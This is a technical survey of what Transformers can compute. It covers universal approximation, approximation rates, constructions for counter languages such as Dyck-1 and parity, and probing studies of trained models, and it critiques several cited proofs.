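Kajitsuka and Sato left open whether the network needs the feed-forward layers in front of the attention layer. Gumaan (2025) claimed in *Universal Approximation Theorem for a Single-Layer Transformer* that it does not, but the proof has a gap. The proof cuts the domain into small regions and gives each region a head, which must recognise the region by a single hyperplane that separates it from all the others. This fails even on the interval from 0 to 1 cut into thirds, because a hyperplane on a line is a point, and no point separates the middle third from both neighbours.

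### Attention without feed-forward layers

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) proved in *Universal Approximation with Softmax Attention* that two attention layers combined with linear maps, without feed-forward layers, can approximate any continuous function on sequences of fixed length.

Their idea is to use softmax to find the nearest of several fixed numbers. Let *y* be a linear function of a token, and spread anchors $L_0, L_1, \dots$ evenly over an interval. Give anchor *k* the score

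$$2yL_k-L_k^2 \;=\; y^2-(y-L_k)^2 .$$

The term $y^2$ is the same for every anchor, so the nearest anchor has the highest score. The left-hand side is linear in *y*, so a query and a key can produce it as a dot product. For the anchors 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 and *y* = 0.6, the scores are 0, 0.2375, 0.35, 0.3375 and 0.2. Multiplying the scores by 1,000 makes softmax put almost all the weight on 0.5. If *y* is greater than 1, the head returns 1, and if *y* is negative, it returns 0. The head therefore computes *y* clamped to [0, 1], to within the spacing of the anchors. Clamped linear functions can replace ReLU units.

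The first attention layer uses such functions to build a bump for each point of a grid over all possible sequences. The second layer finds the grid point whose bump is largest at the input and returns the target's value there. The first layer has *d* heads for every grid point, which comes to 1.6 × 10¹²⁹ heads in the running example.

The linear maps also do more than those in a standard Transformer, where only attention mixes tokens. They act on the whole input matrix, so they can add columns that hold the anchors and combine numbers from different tokens. The theorem shows that softmax can replace ReLU as the source of nonlinearity, but not that a standard Transformer without feed-forward layers is universal. *Attention Mechanism, Max-Affine Partition, and Universal Approximation* (2025) reduces the attention to one layer with one head, also using linear transformations.

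### A test for many kinds of attention

The constructions above each rely on a particular attention formula. Cheng and colleagues assume only token distinguishability. Nobody can test that condition on every finite collection of sequences, but they showed that checking pairs is enough when the layer's output is an analytic function of its weights, meaning that a power series describes it near every point.

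The difference between two tokens' outputs is an analytic function of the weights. If this function is not zero everywhere, it is zero only on a set of volume zero. A finite collection contains finitely many pairs, so the union of these sets also has volume zero, and almost every choice of weights separates all the pairs at once.

Softmax attention passes this test with a single layer. So do attention based on a Gaussian function of the distance between query and key, and the Performer, a variant that avoids computing all *n*² scores. Hard attention is not analytic, and one layer of it fails on the pair [1, 2, 5, 6] and [1, 3, 4, 6]. The proof does not give the number of feed-forward layers. It also gives no lower bound on the separation between tokens, so although almost all weights separate them, the differences may be far too small for a computer to represent.

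All of these theorems fix the sequence length. Furuya and colleagues, whose causal Transformer works at every length, also proved a converse, that one network can approximate the targets for all lengths uniformly only if those targets extend to a single continuous function on continuous signals. Their construction also avoids very large attention scores, because no attention matrix needs to stretch a vector.

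### How fast the error falls

*An Approximation Theory Perspective on Machine Learning* (Mhaskar, Tsoukanis and Jagtap, 2026) distinguishes universality from the rate of approximation, which relates error to model size.

A table that approximates a function of *p* numbers between 0 and 1, using cells of side δ, has $N=(1/\delta)^p$ entries. If the function changes at most in proportion to the distance between inputs, the error is proportional to δ, which equals $N^{-1/p}$. If the function has β bounded derivatives, storing a polynomial instead of a constant in each cell reduces the error to about $\delta^\beta=N^{-\beta/p}$. With *p* = 128, as for eight tokens of width 16, halving the error takes 2¹²⁸ times as many parameters for β = 1 but 2³², about 4.3 billion, for β = 4. This dependence on the number of variables is called the curse of dimensionality.

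*A Theoretical Framework for Prompt Engineering* (2025) gives a complete rate for a Transformer of width *d* with fixed weights. The network reads a prompt of *T* vectors that encodes a feed-forward network of width *r* and depth *L*. For every target with derivatives up to order β bounded by 1, the best prompt brings the error at every point down to at most

$$C\left(\frac{r\,(L-3p)}{\log(8r+8)\,\log(4L)}\right)^{-2\beta/p},$$

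provided that $17\beta^{p+1}3^p p\le r\le d-1$, $L\ge 108\beta^2+3p$ and $T\ge 2(r+1)L$. The constant *C* does not depend on *r* or *L*. For β = 2 and *p* = 8 the exponent is −1/2, so quadrupling the depth roughly halves the error. However, the smallest width to which the bound applies is about 457 million. For *p* = 128 it is about 10¹⁰³.

At a fixed width the number of weights grows in proportion to *L*, so the error falls with twice the classical exponent. *Do Neural Networks Really Beat the Curse of Dimensionality?* (2026) raises the question of whether such gains only reflect how complexity is measured. Counting bits, as for continuous functions in general, suggests that they do. A function with β bounded derivatives can still have a bump of height about $\delta^\beta$ in each cell, so in the worst case the error of a model described by *B* bits cannot fall faster than $B^{-\beta/p}$.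 Networks that achieve the faster rates must therefore store more bits in each number.

Structure in the target can remove the exponential dependence on dimension. Suppose the output is a sum of 128 functions, each of one variable. With δ = 0.1, a separate table for each function takes 1,280 entries in total, while a single table over all the variables needs 10¹²⁸ for the same error. *Approximation Bounds for Transformer Networks with Application to Regression* (2025) lists hierarchical structure and low intrinsic dimension, where the target really depends on few variables, as conditions under which neural networks are known to avoid the curse of dimensionality. It leaves the corresponding conditions for its Transformers to future research.

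### Consistency when the target is known only from data

In these theorems, the weights can be chosen with full knowledge of the target, whereas a learner has only examples. A learning method is universally consistent if, for every distribution of the data, its error converges to the lowest achievable error as the number of examples grows. Ghosh, Bose and Das (2025), in *Transformers Are Universally Consistent*, report this property for a Transformer variant based on hyperbolic geometry, with the ordinary Transformer as a limiting case. They assume independent examples, a bounded input domain, outputs clipped to a range that widens with the sample, and a learner that exactly minimizes the average error on the sample.

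The proof does not establish the result. The letter *t* stands for both the number of tokens in a sequence and the number of examples, and one condition of the theorem cannot be met for any choice of the remaining parameters. It requires a quantity that grows at least as fast as *t* log *t* to tend to zero when divided by a power of *t* with exponent less than 1. The proof also measures the capacity of a single block, although the class of networks allows any number of blocks. With unlimited depth, a network can fit the noise in any finite sample, so an exact minimum on the sample need not be close to the truth. The usual remedy is to let the network grow slowly with the number of examples.

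Consistency would not settle how much data is needed. *Standard Transformers Achieve the Minimax Rate in Nonparametric Regression with $C^{s,\lambda}$ Targets* (2026) addresses that question. The minimax rate is the best that any method can guarantee in the worst case. For smoothness β and *p* variables, the classical minimax rate for the squared error is $m^{-2\beta/(2\beta+p)}$ with *m* examples. With β = 2 and *p* = 128, halving the squared error takes 2³³ times as many examples, about 8.6 billion, so even an optimal method can need an impractical amount of data unless the target has more structure.

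### Why universality cannot rank architectures

Some Transformer designs are not universal. *On the Universality of Transformer Architectures; How Much Attention Is Enough?* (Abbasi and Hooshmand, 2025) cites a proof by Luo and colleagues that Transformers with only relative positional encodings cannot approximate certain continuous functions. If all tokens are identical, every weighted average of their values is the same, so every position gets the same output and the network cannot label each token with its position.

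Universality does little to distinguish the designs that have it. Abbasi and Hooshmand tabulate seven Transformer variants, from full attention to a simple global sum, and all seven are universal approximators. Cybenko's network with one hidden layer is also universal at a fixed sequence length, if it reads the whole sequence as a single list of numbers.

Yun and colleagues compared sparse attention patterns on a task in which the network had to copy a string of 127 symbols. With two attention layers, the star pattern reached 29.7% accuracy, while a pattern that combines nearby tokens with tokens at regular intervals reached 100%. Both left out 87% of the connections, and both satisfy the conditions of the universality theorem. With four layers, the star pattern reached only 83.6%. Yun and colleagues suggested that its mostly local connections made it hard to copy distant tokens. In language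 modelling, however, the star pattern was among the best at every sparsity level they tried. The theorem allows unlimited depth and covers both patterns, so it doesn't predict the gap in copying or its disappearance on ordinary text.

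## Transformers recognise Dyck-1, Shuffle-Dyck and other counter languages

The universality theorems show that Transformers can approximate functions on inputs of one fixed length, usually with networks too large to build. However, a two-layer Transformer with a handful of weights, all known explicitly, recognises balanced brackets at every length.

In 2020 Bhattamishra and colleagues proved that a masked Transformer can recompute a count at every position by averaging. A counter machine instead updates its counter at each symbol and carries it to the next, which the Transformer cannot do because it computes each position's vector afresh from the tokens it can see.

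### Counting by averaging

Their construction for Dyck-1 has one attention head and vectors of width two. An opening bracket has the embedding (+1, −1) and a closing bracket (−1, +1). All keys are zero, so, as in the *aab* example, each of the *i* tokens visible from position *i* gets the weight 1/*i*. The values equal the embeddings. If the first *i* tokens contain $O_i$ opening and $C_i$ closing brackets, attention returns

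$$a_i=\left(\frac{O_i-C_i}{i},\ \frac{C_i-O_i}{i}\right).$$

The difference $O_i-C_i$ is the depth, which the counter machine keeps in its counter. Attention outputs this difference divided by *i*, which doesn't change its sign. A ReLU layer then replaces any negative entry with zero, so the second entry is positive exactly when closing brackets outnumber opening ones. The two strings from the counter-machine example illustrate this.

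| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **(())**: depth | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Depth divided by position | 1 | 1 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Second entry after ReLU | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **())(**: depth | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Depth divided by position | 1 | 0 | −1/3 | 0 |
| Second entry after ReLU | 0 | 0 | 1/3 | 0 |

A string is balanced if the second entry is zero at every position and the depth is zero at the end. The string `)(` ends at depth zero but is unbalanced, because the second entry is nonzero at the third position.

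To classify the string at the last position, the network has to collect these violations from all earlier positions. In *The Transformer Cookbook*, a second layer does this by averaging them, again with uniform attention. The average is 0 for (()) and (0 + 0 + 1/3 + 0)/4 = 1/12 for ())(. The string is balanced if both this average and the final depth are zero. A later proof shows that no one-layer Transformer whose size stays fixed as strings get longer can recognise a Dyck language, so the second layer is necessary.

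All scores are equal, so softmax and hard attention give the same weights and the construction works with either. Strobl and colleagues list its other conditions as a causal mask, no positional encoding, no layer normalisation and no residual connections. The last condition is only for convenience, since the version in the *Cookbook* has residual connections and writes each new result into an unused entry of the vector.

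### The price is a shrinking margin

The weights do not depend on the length, so this is a single model in the strict sense. But it has to distinguish a depth of 0 from a depth of 1, and at position *i* these appear as 0 and 1/*i*. Bhattamishra and colleagues conclude that with *r* bits of precision the construction works up to lengths exponential in *r*. With a fixed number of bits, it fails on long enough strings, because the final ratio for a string with a single unmatched bracket rounds to zero and the network accepts the string.

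Even with exact arithmetic, the network cannot turn these numbers into a yes or no at every length, because its feed-forward layers compute continuous functions. A continuous function that returns 1 at zero must also return something close to 1 at 1/*n* once *n* is large enough, so no fixed layer can accept zero and reject 1/*n* for every *n*. The average of the violations is smaller still. For example, in 499 copies of `()` followed by `)(`, the only violation is at position 999 and equals 1/999, and averaging it over 1,000 positions leaves about one millionth. The *Cookbook* offers two solutions. Either something outside the network tests whether the final numbers are exactly zero, or the builder fixes a maximum length and chooses weights that make the function steep enough for it, which gives a family of models, one for each maximum length, instead of a single model.

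Layer normalisation, which the construction leaves out, offers another solution. Wen, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, put a start token in front of the string and use uniform attention in the first layer. The average then contains two numbers, the depth and 1, each divided by the number of visible tokens. Normalisation removes this common factor, leaving a result that depends only on the depth. The distance between depths 0 and 1 therefore stays the same however long the string is, as long as the arithmetic can still represent the small numbers before normalisation.

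### More counters, and the limits of the theorem

For Shuffle-Dyck, the construction uses two entries per bracket type, and each token changes only the entries of its own type. In ([)], the depth of the round brackets is 1, 1, 0, 0 and that of the square brackets is 0, 1, 1, 0. Neither depth goes below zero and both end at zero, so the network accepts the string. The same averages could not enforce proper nesting, because they are identical after ([ and after [(, but with proper nesting the next closing bracket must be ] in the first case and ) in the second.

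Bhattamishra and colleagues apply the method to Boolean expressions in prefix notation, where each operator comes before its arguments. The counter holds the number of expressions still needed. A start token sets it to 1, an operator with *r* arguments adds *r* − 1, and a truth value subtracts 1. For ∧ ¬ 0 1, which means "(not 0) and 1", the counter runs 1, 2, 2, 1, 0.

Their proof accepts an expression if the counter never becomes negative and ends at zero, as with brackets. This rule is too weak because it accepts the string 0 ¬, whose operator has no argument, since the counter goes through 1, 0, 0. The counter must stay positive until the last token. The averages contain enough information to check this, so the conclusion still holds.

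The paper also has a more general lemma, which covers a restricted class of counter machines. In these machines, each symbol always changes the counters by the same amounts, the state depends only on the latest symbol, and the machine checks which counters are zero only at the end of the string. One such machine recognises the language of strings with equally many *a*'s, *b*'s and *c*'s in any order. The lemma doesn't cover Dyck-1, because a machine of this kind must accept both (()) and )(() or reject both, though only the first is balanced. The two strings have the same number of each bracket and end with the same one. Dyck-1, Shuffle-Dyck and Boolean expressions therefore need their own proofs, with a check at every position.

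The results fall well short of covering all counter languages, because general counter machines have none of these restrictions and can also reset a counter. A single layer without positional encodings cannot handle resets. Suppose the symbol `#` cancels everything before it, so that a string is valid if the part after `#` is balanced. Then `)#()` is valid and `#)()` is not. Both contain the same tokens and end with the same one, so a single attention layer computes the same vector at the last position of each.

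In experiments on this language, one-layer models with only a causal mask got 45.1% of strings right at the training lengths. Two-layer models got 100% at those lengths and 99.2% on longer strings. In the second layer, the vector at # can already depend on the symbols before it.

### What small Transformers learned in 2020

Bhattamishra and colleagues trained Transformers on nine counter languages and eighteen regular languages, which finite automata can recognise. The models were tiny even for the time, with at most four layers and between 117 and 17,888 parameters. For comparison, they also trained LSTMs, recurrent networks that read one token at a time and carry a memory vector in which they can keep a counter.

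The models received only valid strings and had to predict, at each position, every character that could come next. After (( either bracket can follow, while after () only an opening bracket or the end of the string can. A string counted as correct only if the model predicted the right set at every position. Under this strict measure, guessing scores close to zero.

For most languages, the training set had 10,000 strings of up to 50 characters, and the test strings had up to 150. The language $a^nb^nc^n$ has only one string for each *n*, so the models were trained on its first 50 strings, which have 3 to 150 characters, and tested on strings of up to 450. Some models had a causal mask but no positional encoding, while others also had absolute encodings, which label each position, or relative encodings.

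| Percentage of strings fully correct | Shuffle-Dyck, two types: 2–50 (training lengths) | 52–100 | 102–150 | $a^nb^nc^n$: 3–150 (training lengths) | 153–300 | 303–450 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 97.8 |
| Transformer, causal mask only | 100 | 100 | 93.0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Transformer, absolute encodings | 100 | 85.2 | 63.3 | 100 | 62.1 | 5.3 |
| Transformer, relative encodings | 100 | 51.6 | 3.8 | 100 | 31.3 | 22.0 |

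Every model was perfect at the training lengths. On longer strings, the Transformers with only a mask and no positional encodings did about as well as the LSTMs, and those with positional encodings did much worse. The pattern was the same with four bracket types, where the Transformers with only a mask scored 98.8% on the longest strings, those with absolute encodings 20.8% and those with relative encodings 5.5%. On Boolean expressions with five operators, the Transformers with only a mask beat the LSTMs, 99.0% to 96.0%.

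These scores are averages over the best five of about 162 combinations of settings for each language, so they describe well-tuned models rather than typical ones.

Bhattamishra and colleagues attribute the failures to positional encodings that appeared at test time but did not occur in training. The construction suggests why leaving the encodings out does no harm here, since a count does not depend on where the brackets are. A network that receives encodings could in principle ignore them, so the gap between the models comes from training and not from a limit on what the architecture can express.

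The shrinking margin may account for some of the 7% of long Shuffle-Dyck strings that the mask-only models got wrong. Suppose a model marks a closing bracket as possible when *w* times the depth ratio exceeds a threshold *b*. Strings of up to 50 characters only require *b* to be below *w*/49, the value for depth 1 at position 49. Strings of up to 150 require it to be below *w*/149. Any threshold in between fits the training data but fails on some longer strings. However, training on $a^nb^nc^n$ also leaves a range of thresholds like this, and the models' accuracy did not drop on longer strings of that language.

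### What the trained models compute

If a trained network works like the construction, some of its internal values should equal the depth divided by the position. Bhattamishra and colleagues checked this by plotting the attention-layer outputs of the smallest models that generalised on Shuffle-Dyck and on Boolean expressions. The outputs had a correlation of about 0.99 with the predicted ratios. The attention weights were nearly uniform, and the value vectors of opening and closing brackets had opposite signs and similar sizes.

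For Boolean expressions, an operator with three arguments had a value almost three times as large as an operator with one, whereas the construction would give them 2 and 0. This difference doesn't matter, because subtracting 1 from the average afterwards has the same effect as subtracting 1 from every token's value beforehand. So the trained network seems to use a slightly different form of the same algorithm.

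In *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks*, Grant and colleagues (2025) found a similar contrast between architectures. Recurrent networks can develop a number variable that they carry forward and update, while shallow Transformers learn solutions that do not rely on a running state.

In *Emergent Stack Representations in Modeling Counter Languages Using Transformers*, Tiwari, Gupta and Hahn (2025) trained Transformers with one layer, four heads and absolute positional encodings on Dyck-1 and on Shuffle-Dyck with two, four and six bracket types. They then trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to predict the depth of the stack of open brackets for one bracket type from the network's internal vectors. Such a stack contains copies of only one symbol, so its depth describes it completely and it is equivalent to a counter. They trained the probes on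 8,000 strings and tested them on 2,000.

A probe can score well without the network encoding anything useful, for instance by always guessing the most common depth. The study therefore trained control probes on scrambled labels and reported selectivity, the accuracy of the real probe minus that of the control. Singh (2026), in *Causal Evidence of Stack Representations in Modeling Counter Languages Using Transformers*, lists results including a selectivity of 48.8 percentage points for Dyck-1, and 68.7, 83.6 and 85.8 points for one of the stacks in the versions with two, four and six bracket types.

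The depth can thus be read from the vectors. The numbers are consistent with the averaging construction but do not confirm it. These models received positional encodings, so a probe might partly recover the depth by combining the ratio with the position, even if the network never computes the depth itself. Tiwari and colleagues also did not claim that the network uses this information.

Singh tested this on similar one-layer models, which had perfect accuracy on held-out strings. He removed the component of the final vectors along the direction that mattered most to the probe, then passed the result to the output layer. The share of strings the models got entirely right fell to nearly zero, while removing random directions had no effect. Singh concludes that the stack representation is necessary for the model's performance and that no other encoding partly compensates for its loss.

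The second conclusion goes too far. In *Refit the Probe*, Yuhang Jiang (2026) removed a probe's direction in the same way from several kinds of networks, then trained a new probe on the altered vectors. In a four-layer Transformer trained to report bracket depth, the new probe was as accurate as the old one, at 100%, so other directions still held the information. Singh's result therefore shows that the output layer reads the direction he removed, but it doesn't rule out other copies of the depth in the network.

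A stricter test is to remove directions until no linear probe beats chance, then compare the loss of accuracy with the loss from removing the same number of random directions. When Jiang did this with two pretrained models, the models lost 71% and 89% of their accuracy, compared with less than 3% for random directions. This supports the view that networks use the quantities probes find, at least on the state-tracking tasks in that study.

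Other bracket languages lead to a different mechanism. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained two-layer Transformers on properly nested brackets with 20 to 40 types and a limited depth. To predict a closing bracket, a model needs the type of the latest unclosed opening bracket, which a count does not supply. The trained models looked up the type in the second layer, where each closing bracket put almost all its attention on the matching opening bracket. Blocking that connection lowered accuracy on distant pairs by 97 percentage points, compared with 1.4 for blocking a random connection.

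Probes could also recover the depth from these models, but removing it had almost no effect. Jiang's objection applies here too, since the depth may have survived in other directions. The blocked-connection result is more secure because it does not rely on a probe. On Shuffle-Dyck, attention was spread evenly. That language has no single token to look up, because what may come next depends on the totals.

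### Simpler languages on which the same models failed

The LSTMs got all the regular languages in the table below right, but the Transformers, which had positional encodings in these tests, did not. Regular languages might be expected to be easier than Shuffle-Dyck, because every regular language is also a counter language that a machine can recognise without any counters.

| Language | Training lengths | Longer strings |
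|---|---|---|
| Parity | 68.7% | 0% |
| $(aa)^*$, an even number of *a*'s | 100% | 0% |
| $D_1$, repetitions of *ab* | 100% | 100% |
| $D_2$ | 74.6% | 3.1% |
| $D_4$ | 90.2% | 3.3% |
| $D_{12}$ | 95.8% | 1.5% |

The language $D_n$ consists of strings of balanced brackets, with *a* for opening and *b* for closing, nested at most *n* deep. Each $D_n$ is star-free, meaning that union, concatenation and complement are enough to describe it, without an operator for unlimited repetition. Star-free languages are among the simplest regular languages and never require counting modulo a number, as parity does. Yet the Transformers failed on these languages, although they had perfectly learned Dyck-1, which has the same brackets but no depth limit.

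Part of the reason is that networks without positional encodings, like those with only relative encodings, give every position the same output when all tokens are identical, however many layers they have. This does no harm in Dyck-1, where either bracket may follow any string of opening brackets. In $D_2$, however, another *a* may follow *a* but not *aa*, and the network gives the same output after both. The same argument rules out recognising $(aa)^*$. It also rules out parity, which does not depend on the order of the symbols but reduces to the same problem on strings of 1s.

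The proof for the bounded brackets holds only without a start token. With a start token, attention also returns 1/(*i* + 1) at position *i*, so a feed-forward layer can compare the depth with *n* by comparing depth/(*i* + 1) with *n*/(*i* + 1). A one-layer Transformer can therefore mark the right next characters for $D_n$, with the same shrinking margin as for Dyck-1. The models in the table had positional encodings and so could tell positions apart, but they still did not learn a rule that worked on longer strings.

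Their perfect score on $(aa)^*$ at the training lengths is also misleading. When Bhattamishra and colleagues removed the residual connections, which pass the positional encoding straight to the output, the score fell from 100% to 1.3%. The models had apparently memorised which positions are even.

They then tried other encodings in models without residual connections. The encoding $\cos(i\pi)$, which alternates between −1 and +1, scored 100% at all lengths tested. Trainable encodings learned a similar alternating pattern, but only for the positions in the training data, and scored zero on longer strings. On $(aaaa)^*$, which has a period of four instead of two, $\cos(i\pi)$ scored zero even at the training lengths.

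## Which counting properties attention can and cannot express

A Transformer can recognise Dyck-1 by averaging, but the number that determines the answer shrinks as the string grows. Michael Hahn's 2020 theorem about parity shows that some shrinking of this kind is unavoidable with softmax attention. His proof that Transformers cannot recognise parity covers only those with one form of hard attention, though people often cite it as covering all Transformers.

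### One changed symbol barely moves the output

In *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models*, Hahn (2019) asked how much the output of a softmax Transformer can change when one of its *n* input symbols changes. If every attention score lies between −*A* and *A*, no token can receive a weight above $e^{2A}/(n-1)$. For *A* = 1 and *n* = 1,001, this limit is 0.0074, about seven times the weight each token would get under uniform attention.

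Changing a symbol can change the vector at its own position by a lot, but only a fraction of order 1/*n* of that change reaches each other position. In the next layer, each position averages over one token that changed a lot and many that changed by about 1/*n*, so the average again changes by about 1/*n*. Since the number of layers is fixed, the final vector changes by at most a constant divided by *n*. The constant depends on the weights and grows exponentially with the number of layers, so the bound may be too loose to be useful for short strings.

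In parity, changing any one symbol reverses the correct answer. If that change barely affects a network's output, the network can get both the original and the changed string right only by giving both a probability close to 1/2. Hahn measured this with cross-entropy, a loss that penalises low confidence in the right answer. As strings grow, the loss on parity rises to that of a model that uses only the frequency of each symbol.

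The result for Dyck-2, the properly nested strings over two types of bracket, is weaker. After a prefix such as `([]`, the next closing bracket must be round because the first bracket is round. Changing that first bracket changes the right prediction, but in a long string of length *n* it moves the output by only about 1/*n*. The model therefore ends up guessing the type, which adds one bit of loss each time. This happens on a constant share of prefixes, so the loss stays a fixed amount above the optimum. It need not reach chance level, because the model can still learn when to expect an opening or a closing bracket.

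The same lemma limits a Transformer's confidence on Dyck-1 and $a^nb^n$, because changing one symbol of a valid string makes it invalid. This affects only strings close to a valid one, whereas in parity, changing one symbol flips the answer for every string.

None of this rules out correct answers, since a network that outputs 0.5001 for strings in the language and 0.4999 for the others classifies every string correctly. Hahn explains that a similar theorem about accuracy is out of reach because proving that softmax Transformers cannot evaluate Boolean formulas without error would settle a famous open problem in complexity theory.

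### Hard attention with a single winner fails outright

Hahn proved an exact impossibility result for unique hard attention, in which each head selects a single position. Fixing a small share of the input symbols, say a tenth, can make the output depend on only a bounded number of the others, however long the string is. The proof fixes a few symbols that give the first layer's heads their highest possible scores, so those heads attend to the fixed symbols whatever the rest of the string contains. It then repeats this step for each layer.

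In a long enough string, the network's output therefore does not depend on most of the free symbols. Flipping one of these symbols changes the parity but not the output. The argument holds for any precision, any activation function and any positional encoding.

The argument also covers Dyck-1. If the first fifth of the string is fixed as opening brackets and the last fifth as closing brackets, the middle still determines whether the string is balanced, but the output depends on only a few of the middle symbols. The argument does not apply to the averaging construction, which needs hard attention that divides its weight among tied positions because a head that attends to only one position cannot average.

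Such a network can still recognize the language $a^nb^n$. With suitable positional encodings, one head finds the length of the string and another checks for a *b* in the first half or an *a* in the second half. The network can reject the string if it finds a single misplaced symbol, so it does not need to count.

### A softmax Transformer that recognises parity

*Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention* (Chiang and Cholak, 2022) constructs a two-layer softmax Transformer that recognises parity at every length. It accepts strings with an odd number of 1s, and reversing the sign of its output makes it accept those with an even number instead. The network gives its answer at a classification token in position 0. Let *n* be the number of tokens, including this one, and *k* the number of 1s. The positional encoding gives position *i* the two numbers *i*/*n* and $(-1)^i$. On the string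 10110, where *n* = 6 and *k* = 3, the network works as follows.

1. The first attention layer averages over all tokens, which gives every position *k*/*n* = 3/6 and also 1/*n* = 1/6.
2. A feed-forward layer with three ReLU units compares *k*/*n* with *i*/*n*. It writes 1/*n* at the position where *i* = *k* and zero everywhere else. Position 3 now holds 1/6.
3. In the second attention layer, one head favours odd positions and the other favours even ones, and the network subtracts the second result from the first. With moderate scores of ±1, the heads give position 3 the weights 0.294 and 0.040. The output is (0.294 − 0.040)/6 ≈ 0.042, which is positive, so the number of 1s is odd.

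The network turns the count into a position, whose parity the positional encoding already supplies. For even *n* the output is $\pm 2\tanh(c)/n^2$, where *c* is the size of the scores in the last layer. This gives a probability of 0.511 for the string above and about 0.5000004 for a string of 999 symbols. In Chiang and Cholak's tests, the network correctly classified all strings of up to 1,000 symbols, but its cross-entropy approached one bit as the strings got longer, as Hahn's bound predicts.

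The construction therefore doesn't contradict Hahn. Chiang and Cholak count an answer as correct if it falls on the right side of 1/2, however narrowly, and they rely on an unusual positional encoding.

They also found that layer normalisation can restore confidence, because it rescales a vector with entries *s*, −*s* and zeros to a fixed size, however small *s* is. This breaks Hahn's assumption that a small change in a vector has a small effect. But implementations add a small constant ε to the variance to avoid dividing by zero. With ε > 0 the bound applies again, and in their tests the cross-entropy still rose with length.

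When Chiang and Cholak trained Transformers of the same shape with the same positional encodings, none learned parity. They illustrated the difficulty by varying the one weight that produces *k*/*n*. Its correct value is 1, but in a string with 500 ones, a value of 1.002 changes the count to 501 and reverses the answer. The loss therefore oscillates so quickly around the solution that its gradient is little help in finding it.

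Hahn's bound also assumes that attention scores stay bounded as strings grow. Chiang and Cholak tested lifting this limit on a simpler task, recognising strings that begin with 1. Models trained on strings of about 10 symbols did hardly better than guessing on strings of 1,000, because the many later tokens reduced the weight on the first. Multiplying all scores by log *n*, where *n* is the string length, fixed this. If the first token has score 1 and the rest have 0, the first token's weight becomes *n*/(2*n* − 1), which never falls below one half. The same change raised the BLEU score, a standard measure of translation quality, from 11.4 to 12.4 in English-to-Vietnamese translation when models were trained on sentences of up to 20 tokens and tested on longer ones.

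### C-RASP, a language of counting statements

Yang and Chiang (2024), in *Counting Like Transformers*, defined a small programming language, C-RASP, and proved that every program in it can be compiled into a softmax Transformer. This avoids the laborious work of constructing each Transformer by hand.

A C-RASP program assigns values to every position of a string. Some values are true or false, such as whether the current symbol is *a*, and the program can combine them with "and" and "not". Others are integers, and the basic integer operation counts the positions up to and including the current one where a given statement is true. Programs can add, subtract and compare counts, take the larger or smaller of two, or choose between them depending on a statement. A program accepts a string if the program's last statement is true at the string's last position.

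With `count[P]` for the number of positions so far at which P is true, three programs are:

```
majority (more a's than b's)
  accept = count[a] > count[b]

Dyck-1
  bad    = count[)] > count[(]
  accept = count[bad] = 0  and  count[(] = count[)]

a^n b^n
  bad    = a  and  count[b] ≥ 1
  accept = count[bad] = 0  and  count[a] = count[b]
```

On *abab*, the third program marks position 3 as bad because the *a* there follows a *b*. It rejects the string even though it has equal numbers of *a*s and *b*s.

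The Transformer has a causal mask, a start token and no positional encoding. Each `count` becomes one head with uniform attention. The head returns both the count divided by *i* + 1 and, from the start token, 1/(*i* + 1).

Because counts are integers, two counts *C* and *D* can be compared using *D* − *C* + 1/2, which is at least 1/2 when *C* ≤ *D* and at most −1/2 otherwise. The feed-forward layer clips this number, divided by *i* + 1, to ±0.5/(*i* + 1). It clips every other entry of the vector in the same way, and layer normalisation then scales them all to exactly ±1. Truth values therefore do not shrink as the string gets longer, and one set of weights handles every string. The number of blocks is at most the depth to which the program nests its counts, which is one for majority and two for the other programs.

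This again depends on normalisation without ε. With ε = 0.00001, a common choice, the truth values are about ±0.71 near position 157 and ±0.16 near position 1,000 instead of ±1. Larger weights move the problem to later positions but don't remove it.

C-RASP cannot express parity. On a string of 1s, every count eventually grows linearly with the string's length, so the result of every comparison eventually stops changing, while parity keeps alternating. Yang and Chiang suspect, but have not proved, that C-RASP also cannot express Dyck-2 or the strings that contain two *a*'s in a row. Dyck-2 is easier when nesting depth is at most *D*. *Self-Attention Networks Can Process Bounded Hierarchical Languages* (Yao, Peng and colleagues, 2021) constructs a hard-attention network with *D* + 1 layers that recognises these bounded strings and a two-layer softmax network that generates them.

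### From linear to polynomial conditions on counts

All three programs compare sums and differences of counts. In *The Counting Power of Transformers*, Sälzer, Köcher and colleagues (2025) proved that C-RASP is limited to such comparisons, while softmax Transformers can also compare products. They study counting properties, which are languages, such as majority and parity, where only the number of each letter matters and not the order. C-RASP can express a counting property only if it can be written as linear inequalities, such as "the *a*'s and *b*'s together outnumber twice the *c*'s", combined with "and", "or" and "not". They also showed that softmax Transformers can test inequalities between polynomials of any degree, without a mask or positional encodings.

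One counting condition is that the number of *a*'s times the number of *b*'s exceeds the number of *c*'s. The string *aabbbccccc* satisfies it, since 2 × 3 > 5. With an end marker, the string has 11 tokens.

The first attention layer averages over all tokens and gives every position the proportion of *a*'s, 2/11, and the proportion of end markers, 1/11. A feed-forward layer keeps 2/11 at the three *b*'s and replaces it with zero elsewhere. A ReLU unit can do this because, for any *y* between 0 and 1, ReLU(*y* − (1 − *u*)) equals *y* if *u* = 1 and zero if *u* = 0. In the same way, the layer keeps 1/11 only at the five *c*'s.

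The second attention layer averages again. The first number becomes (2/11) × (3/11) = 6/121 and the second becomes 5/121. The difference is positive, so the network accepts. With one more *c*, the difference is 6/144 − 6/144 = 0, and the network rejects. Each further layer of this kind multiplies by one more count. The margin again shrinks as the input gets longer, as 1/*n*² for a product of two counts and faster for higher degrees, but a number of bits proportional to log *n* is enough to represent it.

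Hard attention that splits its weight among tied positions can express exactly these polynomial conditions if it has no mask and no positional encoding. All positions with the same letter then hold the same vector in every layer, so a head can choose only which letters to attend to, and every number in the network is a ratio of polynomials in the letter counts. This rules out parity, because on strings of a single letter the sign of a polynomial in the length eventually stops changing, while parity keeps alternating. Sälzer and colleagues also credit Hahn with proving that softmax Transformers with a strict causal mask cannot express parity, but Hahn's theorem for softmax limits only the Transformers' confidence.

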